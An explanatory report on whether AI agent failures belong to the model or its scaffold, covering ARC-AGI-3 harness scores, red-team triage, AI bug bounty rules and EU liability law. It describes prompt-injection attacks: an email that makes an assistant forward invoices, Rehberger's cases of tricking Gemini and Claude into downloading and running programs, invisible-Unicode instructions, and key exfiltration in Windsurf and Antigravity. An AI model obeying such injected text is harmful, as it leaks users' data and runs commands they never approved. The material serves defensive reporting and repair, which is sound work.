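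On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published the model's results with two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

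| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost (thousands) | Adapter cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50 | $23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38 | $21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48 | $19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41 | $19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37 | $18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26 | $17 |

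The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is more than 35 points at every setting. The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the scaffold. Scores vary by 45 points across the settings in the Standard harness and by only 3 in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so the small differences between the adapter scores may be due to chance. The adapter both preserves reasoning and uses compaction, and we can't tell from the table which mattered more.

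ARC Prize says that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard score shows how well a model plays when it must choose what to write down itself, under the same conditions as its competitors, while the adapter score shows how well it plays with the memory features its provider built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, so the lower Standard score is the one that matters for its purposes. A company building a product on OpenAI's API would learn more from the higher adapter score.

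Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which the outlet had also made, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one. But the headline overstates the harness's role. The record score needed both the new model, which added 55 points over Sol in the Standard harness, and the adapter, which added another 37.

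### Why no scaffold is neutral

Even a minimal scaffold makes choices for the model, so the Standard score doesn't measure Astra's ability alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the official scaffold as it was in July. After every action, that scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When reasoning was retained and compaction was switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

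A shared interface can hurt one model's performance more than another's. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues point out that any standard scaffold contains design choices that interact with a model's properties. They also distinguish three ways to read an agent's score: as a fact about the model, about the field's progress, or about the whole agent. Only the last is well defined without further experiments.

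Frozen-context tests are not a neutral baseline either, because some scaffold had to write the context. The statement "This model forwards invoices 12% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the scaffold.

### How good each part should have been

Either a better model or a stricter scaffold would have prevented almost any failure. This is true of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) note in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* that Sol has reached a score of 100 in a scaffold that people designed for the benchmark, while Astra scores between 92.6 and 97.6 in scaffolds it wrote itself. A game that Sol loses can therefore be blamed on its scaffold, based on the first result, or on Sol itself, based on the second.

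If a better scaffold can contain anything, the builder could put the solution in it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize barred such scaffolds from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the builder's.

The verdict therefore depends on a standard of reasonable performance. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, set one such standard after OpenAI published its results for Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every API customer can use, provided that the settings and cost are clearly reported. By that standard, the test was flawed because it discarded Sol's reasoning, but the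 games that Sol still lost with its reasoning retained count against the model.

The email company needs its own standard. It could judge the model against what most models on sale do with the same context, and the scaffold against the precautions that similar products take. If most email assistants ask before sending an attachment to a new address, the missing confirmation is a fault in the scaffold. If none do, the scaffold's design is ordinary, and the model's compliance stands out more. Halpern mentions that considering what is normal also helps with some problem cases for the formal definitions.

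Blame also depends on what people should have known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. Suppose the integrator had good reason to think there was a 10% chance that the model would obey requests in mail. Releasing the product without a confirmation step would have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the leak if the model obeyed, and 0 if it didn't, because there would be no leak. The integrator's degree of blame is therefore 0.1. If the model's documentation had put the chance at 90%, the degree of blame for the same leak would be 0.9. Chockler and Halpern add that their definitions don't settle moral responsibility, because they leave out intentions and alternative actions.

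### Models trained with a particular scaffold

Training can make a model depend on features of its scaffold. OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, and with the conversation summarized once it grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. When such a model does badly in a scaffold that discards its reasoning, the same scores can be attributed to the scaffold, because it removed something the model was trained with, or to the model, because it failed to cope with a condition that other models have to work under.

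*HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) developed models and scaffolds together. GPT-5.5 read failed runs, traced the failures to planning, action or memory, and rewrote those parts of the scaffold. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own successful runs in the new scaffold. After three rounds, the final pair solved 77.2% of the tasks on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use. The final scaffold averaged 71.9% with earlier versions of the model, and the final model averaged 71.1% in earlier scaffolds.

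Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the matched pair of model and scaffold. The evidence is thin, because the percentages imply a test of 114 tasks, on which the gap is only six or seven tasks. On another benchmark, ToolHop, developing only the scaffold added 9.2 points, developing only the model added 5.6, and developing both added 11.8. The combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, whereas a special benefit from matching should have made it larger. Chen and colleagues also leave open whether large models would show the same effect. Still, when a model has learned the conventions of one scaffold, its failure in another may be evidence of little more than the mismatch.

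### Scaffolds that the provider runs or the model writes

The line between model and scaffold can also move. If a program that uses OpenAI's API passes along the identifier of the previous response, OpenAI's service can retain GPT-5.6's reasoning for it. Integrators once had to write this kind of memory management themselves. Now it comes with the model, so an integrator may see "the model" improve or get worse when the provider changes how it shortens conversations, even if the weights stay the same.

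Models also write parts of their own scaffolds. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. If a bug in the third program made Astra lose, the fault would lie in software around the model, but the model would have written that software.

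Lehmann and Vahdati studied this on a larger scale. Each model wrote a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, played five games with it, read the records and revised the scaffold twice without human help. The experiment produced 27 independent series of scaffolds. On the five practice games, the average score rose by 8.4 points. On 20 games that the models never saw during development, it rose by 2.8, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, and 12 of the 27 final scaffolds scored lower than their first versions. In one series, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced linked calls with independent ones and a limited memory, a handicap much like the one OpenAI complained about in the official scaffold. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, and the score fell from 44 to 22.

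In such a case, asking whether the model or the scaffold failed overlooks that the model had two jobs, building the scaffold and playing in it. Lehmann and Vahdati separated them by having one model play in a scaffold that another had built. Two other OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, scored no better in scaffolds built by Sol, so their own play was limiting their scores. Sol scored close to zero in scaffolds built by Claude Sonnet, so those scaffolds were the problem. The researchers didn't test Sol in a scaffold built by Terra, so it's unclear whether Terra is also a poor builder.

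The process for accepting revisions can also fail. No model chose to keep its existing scaffold, although the instructions allowed it. A simple rule that picked whichever version did best on the practice games would have cut the number of declines from 12 to 5. Lehmann and Vahdati devised the rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

An email assistant that writes its own memory notes raises the same problem on a small scale. The note "user approves forwarding invoices" is part of the scaffold when the model reads it, but the model may have written it a week earlier. The company can test writing notes and using them separately by giving one model's notes to another model, but only if its logs record who wrote each note.

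### Whether separating the two is a category error

One could conclude that attributing a failure to either the model or the scaffold is a category error, like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Several researchers come close to this view. Lehmann and Vahdati measure the capability of the complete system, and Chen and colleagues treat the model and scaffold together as the unit to improve.

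If a single leak needed both an obedient model and a missing check in the scaffold, no fact about that run makes the model 60% responsible. Similarly, a rectangle's area can't be divided between its sides, but we can calculate how much it grows when one side gets a centimetre longer. We can also measure how much the failure rate changes from one specified configuration to another, however closely the model and scaffold interact.

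People also have to decide about the model and the scaffold separately. Companies buy models and write scaffolds, and can usually replace one without the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that wrong attributions affect which models get funding, which lines of research grow and which agents companies deploy. Lehmann and Vahdati themselves had to separate builder from player to explain their lowest scores. Anyone comparing the two parts just has to state the reference models and scaffolds, as in the earlier two-by-two grid.

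### Two questions that have answers

A company can ask which change prevents the most failures for its cost, rather than which part is to blame. Suppose the email assistant receives 1,000 messages like the red team's each year. At a 12% failure rate, it would leak 120 invoices. The failure rates below come from the earlier examples, and the costs are invented.

| Change | Leaks prevented per year | Cost per year | Cost per leak prevented |
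|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the prompt line about routine requests | 85 | €500 | €6 |
| Ask the user to confirm each forwarding | 120 | €3,000 | €25 |
| Use a different model | 80 | €8,000 | €100 |

The company should replace the prompt line first, whatever it thinks about blame. It then has to recalculate, because the changes prevent some of the same leaks. With 35 leaks left, the confirmation step costs €86 for each leak it prevents, and the new model costs at least €229. If a leaked invoice costs the company €1,000, the confirmation step is still well worth adding. The costs should include lost usefulness, such as legitimate requests that the assistant now ignores. The figure of 120 also assumes that users always refuse suspicious forwarding, but some will click "yes" out of habit.

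A company can also ask which scaffolds a failure persists in. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 13% in the official scaffold, 38% when it keeps its reasoning, and 100% in Tycho, a scaffold that people designed for the benchmark. An integrator learns more from these three results than from any one of them. Tycho may do less well on new games, though, because its developers used all the public ones when choosing between versions.

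An investigator could test the email assistant's model in ten scaffolds drawn at random from those customers use, sending the same malicious message many times in each. The investigator should decide beforehand what counts as failing, for instance forwarding the invoice in more than 1% of runs. If the model fails in all ten, the investigator can be 95% confident that it would fail in at least 74% of customers' scaffolds. If it fails in only four, and those are the only ones that prompt it to continue after it has stopped, the investigator should name that feature in the finding. Repeating the test in those four with the feature switched off would show whether it is responsible.

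## Sending a red-team finding to the model provider or the integrator

A finding leads to a repair only if it reaches someone who can change the faulty part and includes enough detail for them to reproduce the failure. The red team that tested the email assistant may not know whether to contact the integrator or the model provider. Running a few of the experiments from earlier sections in a sensible order will often settle this.

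### Triage in five steps

The integrator can usually run the triage, because it has the scaffold and can call the model. The steps below show how the triage might go for the email assistant. The results are invented, and those in steps 1 and 4 come from the earlier ablation.

1. Reproduce the failure in the original configuration, with the same model version, prompts, memory and settings. The company sends the red team's email 400 times, and the assistant forwards the invoice in 48 runs (12%).
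2. Try the same attack in a minimal scaffold. The company gives the model a one-sentence system prompt and the two mail tools, without stored memory or automatic continuation. The invoice goes out in 10 of 400 runs (2.5%).
3. Try other models in the original scaffold. Model B forwards the invoice in 16 of 400 runs (4%) and model C in 28 (7%).
4. Check whether a change to a permission or a tool removes the harm. With a confirmation step that the test user refuses, no invoices go out, although the model still tries to send one in 47 runs.
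5. Send the finding to whoever can act on it. Here that means both the integrator and the provider.

The integrator and the provider both have something to fix. The integrator's scaffold makes the failure about five times as common, and other models fail in it too. The provider's model sometimes obeys the stranger even when the scaffold doesn't encourage this. If the forwarding tool comes from another firm and has no setting that limits recipients, that firm should receive the finding as well.

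A failure that occurs with every model, but only in the original scaffold, should go to the integrator. If one model fails in several scaffolds where other models succeed, the report should go to the provider first. A failure that appears wherever agents use a particular tool should go to the tool's maker. If the failure occurs only with a particular model in a particular scaffold, both the provider and the integrator need the report, because neither is likely to discover the problem by testing its own part.

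Step 1 can fail for uninteresting reasons. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) explains that when a reported failure doesn't recur, staff can't tell whether they set up the test wrongly, the report is mistaken, or the failure happens once in a hundred attempts. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the company needs 24 runs if the failure rate is 12% and about 300 if it is 1%.

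A clean result in step 2 doesn't rule out the model as the cause either, because the minimal scaffold may lack whatever triggers the mistake, such as a long history or a misleading note. In that case, the company can run a frozen-context test on one of the failed runs.

If customers are already using the product, step 4 should come first. The company can switch off forwarding the same day and look for the cause afterwards, as long as it keeps a copy of the old configuration for the other steps.

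### What each party can change

The times in this table are rough estimates, since a firm's testing and release schedule can matter more than the work itself.

| Party | What it can change | Likely time | Products that benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, including what the model refuses | Weeks to months | Every product that adopts the new version |
| Model provider | Filters on its own servers | Days to weeks | Every product that uses those servers |
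| Integrator | Prompts, memory rules, tool design, permissions and confirmation steps | Hours to days | Its own product |
| Tool maker | The tool's description, input checks and available restrictions | Days to weeks | Every agent that installs the update |

Individual cases broadly fit this. OpenAI's fix for the fault Fitch found in Codex's scaffold is dated one day after his report. By contrast, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) describes Google's remedy for unsafe model behaviour as "long-term, model-wide safety training".

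A provider's changes can do more damage because they reach more products. A new filter that blocks a harmless request blocks it for every customer. The provider therefore has to test a change against many uses it doesn't control, while the email company can test a confirmation step on one assistant.

### Repairing the scaffold when the model made the mistake

The model made the mistake of obeying a stranger, but the confirmation step is still the better first repair. The company can add it quickly, and it stops the forwarding whenever the user refuses, however the attacker words the request. Training can make the mistake rarer, but probably can't eliminate it. Google has observed that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safety training), and that stopping them all may not be feasible. Prompt injection is probably similar, since an attacker can also reword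 an injected request without limit.

*Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (Embrace The Red, 2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that Google's code editor Antigravity, the scaffold in this case, by default let the model decide whether a command was safe to run without asking the user. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse obviously malicious commands, but with a few tricks Rehberger got both to download a program from the internet and run it. He regards such refusals as "suggestions, and not a security boundary". Under step 3 of the triage, this finding would go to the Antigravity team because the attack worked with models from two providers.

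The provider should still hear about the model's part in a failure, because other products may have the same weakness and no confirmation step. Another of Rehberger's findings shows how long such a weakness can last. Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible Unicode characters. He first reported this before February 2024, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and it still worked in Antigravity in late 2025. Google had not fixed the problem in the model or the API, so applications built on Gemini inherited it. An integrator that knows about the invisible characters could delete them before they reach the model, and Google could delete them for all integrators at the API.

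A provider may reasonably decide that one report of a 2.5% failure rate doesn't justify retraining. But because it receives reports from many integrators, it can notice when several describe the same weakness, which no single integrator could.

### What the report must contain

The provider doesn't have the integrator's scaffold, and the integrator can't see inside the provider's servers. A report that both can use should include:

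- the exact model version, the company hosting it, the settings, the dates of the runs and any identifiers that the API returned for the calls
- the scaffold version, with its system prompt, stored memory, time and step limits, and rules for retrying and continuing
- the full context of the call that went wrong, the definitions of every tool available to the model, and its raw output
- the malicious text, where it entered, and the starting state of the test mailbox
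- the number of runs and failures in each condition, including conditions in which nothing went wrong, and the rule for counting a failure
- what the agent should have done, and what it actually changed in the environment

A video or screenshot can't replace these details. Google found that even a well-written report with a clear recording was sometimes not enough to reproduce a failure, partly because closely related models respond differently and fine-tuning changes over time. Failures were also harder to reproduce when system prompts differed or an attack took several turns.

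The red team should report failure rates per run and, if the scaffold retries, per attempt. "The assistant can be made to forward invoices" could be true whether the attack worked once in 400 attempts or 399 times. The provider also needs to know whether the red team chose the email because it was the most successful of several hundred. If so, the rate from the runs used to choose it will usually be too high, and the red team should measure it again in new runs.

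If the attack targets a provider's own product, a conversation identifier can save the reporter some of this work. Microsoft asks for one in its *Copilot Bounty Program*, and users get it by typing a command in the chat. For a closed event in early 2026, Microsoft also asked researchers to describe how they expected the system to behave. This is useful because engineers can agree on what an agent did but disagree on whether it was a fault.

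An identifier helps less when the scaffold belongs to someone else, because the provider's logs show the calls it received but not how the scaffold produced them. An integrator that doesn't want to share its system prompt or customers' mail can instead send the provider the minimal-scaffold version from step 2, with an invented mailbox and a short program that repeats the test. If the failure occurs only with the confidential prompt, the integrator can replace the sensitive parts and check that the failure rate stays about the same.

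### What the bounty programmes accept

Many companies run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. Those at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft mostly reward attacks that harm another user or gain unauthorised access. They exclude or separately handle most cases in which a model only writes something it shouldn't.

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March to cover misuse of its products that doesn't count as a conventional security flaw. Its safety and security teams assess reports together and may pass them between their programmes. Anthropic's May 2026 policy limits its security bounty to infrastructure and code, while the separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for jailbreaks.

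Google's AI bug bounty programme, which dates from October 2025, covers prompt injection only when it changes or leaks someone's data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists among the qualifying examples an injection that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* is therefore too broad in reporting that prompt injection is out of scope.

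| Programme | Prompt injection and unsafe agent actions it accepts | What it excludes or sends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Injection that makes an agent leak data or act harmfully at least 50% of the time; other agent actions with plausible, material harm | Jailbreaks; content violations without a demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in code and infrastructure, including ways around Claude Code's permission prompt; the policy doesn't name prompt injection | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which go to a separate address |
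| Anthropic, model safety | None specifically; it pays for jailbreaks that work across many questions about biological threats | Ordinary software flaws |
| Google, AI products | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information | Jailbreaks and alignment issues, which go to the product's feedback button |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Injection with a security impact on someone other than the attacker | Flaws in OpenAI's model, which go to OpenAI; leaks of the system prompt |

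Google explained in 2024 that it leaves jailbreaks out of its reward programme because they typically affect only the session of the person who wrote them and because duplicates are hard to identify. Identifying duplicates matters because the programme pays the first person to report a flaw. This is easier for scaffold faults, where two reports are duplicates if one code change fixes both. Anthropic, for example, pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

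OpenAI's 50% threshold saves its staff from investigating failures they can't reproduce, but it also excludes some serious ones. The invoice attack, which works 12% of the time, would not qualify even if the assistant were an OpenAI product. An attacker who sent six such emails would have a 54% chance of getting at least one invoice, assuming independent attempts. The threshold is hard to apply in small tests. An attack that works 60% of the time would succeed in fewer than half the runs in about one in eight sets of 20.

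Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems rates an attack by its effect and by how much the victim has to do. An injection that sends out another user's data is "Critical" if it needs no user interaction and "Important" if it needs at least one click. Adding a confirmation step to an agent could therefore lower the rating, even though the model would still make the same mistake.

The reward also depends on how Microsoft classifies the flaw. Its Copilot programme pays up to $30,000 for code injection but at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. A report that qualifies under several categories earns the highest award among them. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to present a finding as a software fault where they can.

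These programmes mainly cover the companies' own products, so none is designed for the email assistant. If the assistant ran on Claude, the red team could write to Anthropic's address for model safety issues. Reporting would be harder if it ran on Gemini. Google's feedback button automatically records the user's context and the model version, but another firm's mail program may not have a feedback button, or may send the feedback only to that firm.

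Some bounty programmes, such as Mozilla's 0DIN, cover products from several companies. 0DIN accepts findings about agent applications such as Cursor, Copilot and Perplexity's Comet browser. It pays $2,500 to $7,500 for findings that let an attacker make the application change data without permission, and $5,000 to $15,000 for those that let an attacker run unauthorised commands. 0DIN has a separate list for models, under which it pays $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety rules. The two lists don't fully separate model findings from scaffold findings, because the model list also includes escapes from a sandbox through code or tools, and a sandbox is normally part of the scaffold.

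### Findings that companies refused or passed on

In May 2025, Rehberger reported several flaws in Windsurf, an AI code editor, to its developers. Google later paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's code and built its own editor, Antigravity, on it, with the flaws still there. One flaw let a malicious instruction in a file make the agent read a developer's secret keys and send them to an outside server. It isn't clear whether Google knew of the earlier reports. The case shows that a scaffold fault can also spread to other products, so an integrator that licenses its code to others should pass on its open security reports with it.

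Google flagged one report about Antigravity as "intended behavior", according to a post by Willison. It also listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues, which it was working on but which didn't qualify for rewards. In that list, as quoted in a forum thread on Brian Lovin's website, Google concedes that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". A reporter should ask whether the company considers the behaviour intended, which suggests that nobody will change it, or a known issue, which suggests that someone will.

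Google did fix a later finding that involved a clear fault in the code. *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*, a notice from Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team, explains that Antigravity's file-search tool didn't check its input properly. Combined with the agent's permission to create files, this let an attacker get around the editor's strictest security setting. The attack began with prompt injection, but Google could stop it by fixing the tool, without making the model immune to prompt injection.

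Some rules make the user responsible. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other programs on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a vulnerability and holds the user who switched on the mode responsible. Microsoft's event in early 2026 similarly excluded insecurely designed agents that users had built themselves, which puts those users in the integrator's position. These exclusions are reasonable if the product explains the risk when the user makes the choice, but many users won't know that a model can follow instructions it reads in a file.

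Under Microsoft's rule about OpenAI's models, a researcher outside both companies has to decide whether a Copilot failure comes from OpenAI's model before knowing where to report it, but can't run Copilot's scaffold with another model to find out. A report sent to OpenAI would reach staff who can't inspect Microsoft's scaffold. It would be safer for the company that receives the report to triage and forward it, as OpenAI does between its own two programmes.

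A company that refuses a report isn't necessarily neglecting AI flaws. In the first year of Google's rewards for generative AI, about one in six of more than 140 reports led to a fix, similar to the rate across its other bounty programmes. Developers can also disagree with a reporter about where to fix a fault, as happened in the issue trackers for coding agents.

### Coordinated disclosure and CVE records

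In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the firms that can repair it and gives them time to do so before publishing. Security researchers have refined the practice over about three decades, and much of the guidance comes from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, says coordination is especially difficult when one flaw affects several AI systems. It cites the Vultron protocol, which uses a set of formal states to describe a case with several parties, such as whether a vendor knows about the flaw and has a fix ready.

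In the email case, suppose the integrator has added its confirmation step and wants to publish while the provider is still testing a new filter. Publishing the malicious email now would do little harm to the integrator's customers but would expose other assistants on the same model. The provider is the only party likely to know who else uses the model, so it should warn those customers in time for them to add their own confirmation steps before the details become public.

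*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it affects. Several current bounty programmes have narrower rules, and some of these could hinder such sharing. Anthropic's security policy asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw without its written permission, although they can report similar flaws in other companies' services. Its model safety programme requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved jailbreaks. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication, but describes its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". A red team should therefore agree on who may receive a finding before submitting it.

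A CVE record identifies a public flaw by its number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a shared catalogue run by the nonprofit MITRE. The record normally names the affected product and versions, so users can check whether they have a repaired version. This works for agent products when the flaw is in the scaffold or the complete product. In 2025, for example, Microsoft assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, an attack in which one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data.

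A weakness in a model fits the format less well. It appears at a rate that depends on the scaffold, rather than being either present or absent, and a provider may change the model without giving it a new version number. *FLARE-AI* notes that MITRE recognises some CVEs for machine learning, but that the system has no precedent for many cases specific to it.

If the email company published a CVE record, it could list the version with the confirmation step as the fixed version. Someone who searched the name of a calendar assistant built on the same model would not find that record. The record would be more useful if it also gave the model version and the failure rate in the minimal scaffold, because other integrators could then search for their model and repeat the test.

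## Legal responsibility of model providers and integrators

A company can be legally responsible for a failure that began in a part it didn't build, because courts and regulators mostly ask who put the product on the market, who controlled it and who could have prevented the harm. The email assistant's customer, for example, will normally claim from the integrator even if experiments trace the failure to the model. Evidence about the cause matters more when the integrator later tries to recover its losses from the model provider.

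Two EU laws cover much of the legal responsibility of model providers and integrators. The AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce with fines, and the new Product Liability Directive gives people a right to compensation for certain kinds of harm.

### What a model provider must tell integrators

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for firms that want to build on their models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this documentation must give integrators a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, although providers may protect their trade secrets. Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt, unless the Act classes the model as powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

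Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists the minimum information that providers of general-purpose models must give integrators. It includes the model's intended tasks, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and how it interacts with outside software. These details could prevent some mismatches between model and scaffold, but the list doesn't mention failure rates or prompt injection. An integrator could argue that a model's tendency to follow injected instructions is a limitation it needed to be warned about, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed such a warning must be.

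An integrator that only writes prompts and tools around a model doesn't become the model's provider. Even a firm that fine-tunes the model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### When a company takes on high-risk duties

The email assistant's integrator is still the provider of an AI system, because it develops the assistant and sells it under its own name. The Act's heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants and safety components of certain regulated products. A firm that builds a high-risk agent on someone else's model has these duties from the start.

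Other companies can acquire them later. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

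A customer who starts using the email assistant to rank job applicants by their messages has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The integrator must then supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The integrator has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

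Such a statement may also affect how regulators classify the assistant. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its instructions and marketing don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may still change them.

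Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its models, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. It would be a sensible place to settle who keeps which logs, how much notice the model provider gives before changing a model, and whether the integrator may send the model provider frozen contexts for testing.

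Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need such an agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models do, even if the model is open. A firm that lets anyone download its model probably can't sign an agreement with every integrator. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more broadly that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act.

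The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened these rules but delayed them. It added AI models to the list of supplies that need a written agreement, and made breaches of the duties to cooperate and to sign agreements punishable by fines. It also moved the start of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, to two later dates:

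| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are regulated products or their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's model might count as such a change, but the Omnibus doesn't address that case.

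### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, or identify which part of the software failed. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

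The maker of the finished product is liable for the damage. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's maker controlled or approved its integration. A model that an agent reaches through an API probably counts as a component, because the Directive includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs in order to work. Courts have not yet confirmed this for AI models under the new rules.

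A component maker is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions it received from the product's maker. To support this defence, a model provider could use a scaffold swap or an ablation to argue that the integrator's design was at fault. The integrator has no matching defence against the injured person, because a defective component makes the integrator's product defective too.

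If both firms are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either one. The firm that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The Directive doesn't set a formula for dividing the cost, so a court could treat a Shapley split as expert evidence but wouldn't have to follow it. An integrator can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from a software component supplier that is a micro or small enterprise.

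Several rules make it easier to prove a claim about a complicated product. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

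A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after the sale. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this defence does not apply when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, which includes updates that the manufacturer allows another firm to supply. An integrator whose assistant automatically switches to each new version of a model may therefore be liable for a fault that the model provider introduced months after the sale.

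### Which products and losses the Directive covers

The new rules apply to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so the two regimes will run side by side for a time (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). A substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules, which could matter for agents whose scaffolds change every week.

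Member states must first put the Directive into national law. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day on Mondaq, found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026, while ten other states had published drafts. The drafts differed in ways that could affect claims. In mid-November, Legal 500 still gave the deadline as 9 December. If a state misses the deadline, its courts would generally keep applying existing national law to disputes between private parties, interpreting that law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

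The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover pure financial loss or breaches of privacy by themselves. Only natural persons can claim. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), firms that sell agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money an agent loses.

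Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, which leaves those claims to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in late October that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back (*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

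### Rulings and statutes outside the EU

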